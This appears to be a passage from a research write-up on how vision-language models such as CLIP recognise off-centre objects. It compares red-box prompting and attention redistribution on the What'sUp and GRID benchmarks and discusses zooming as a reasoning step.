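| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
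| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.5 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.2 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.6 | 24.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

On What'sUp, red boxes raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across 17 models, with effects ranging from a gain of 40 points to a loss of 10. They also lowered accuracy on central objects in 14 of the 17 models. A drop in central accuracy narrows the gap between central and off-centre accuracy even when off-centre accuracy doesn't improve. With ViTamin-L, for example, the gap shrank from 34.5 to 22.2 points because central accuracy fell by 13 points while off-centre accuracy fell by only 1. The boxes cover part of the picture and make it look unlike most training photographs, which may explain the losses.

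Attention redistribution raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 8.9 points across the four models in the table, and central accuracy rose or stayed about the same. But GRID shows almost no reduction in position dependence, with an average gap of 3.45 points before redistribution and 3.43 after. With red boxes, the gap grew to 4.80 points, and accuracy fell for both central and off-centre objects.

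This difference between the tests probably arises because What'sUp images contain a second object. A model may now mention the pot as well as the chair, which is useful in cluttered scenes but does not mean that it recognises a lone object near the edge any better.

### Zooming as a step in reasoning

Some multimodal models, which work with both text and images, can now crop and enlarge parts of a picture while working out an answer. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, was an early example. Given a photo of a kitchen, the model can zoom in on the worktop and then name the kettle. This changes the framing before the final answer, as RCOR does, but the model selects where to zoom and can crop again if the first crop shows nothing useful. If the software crops the original file, the enlarged view also recovers detail lost when the image was first shrunk.

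Researchers could separate better recognition from better searching by running the same model with and without its zoom tool on objects pasted at several sizes and positions. If the tool reduces dependence on framing, it should help most with small objects and those near the edge. Researchers could also turn the tool off and give the model images cropped by hand around the object. Any remaining errors are unlikely to come from a failure to find the object.
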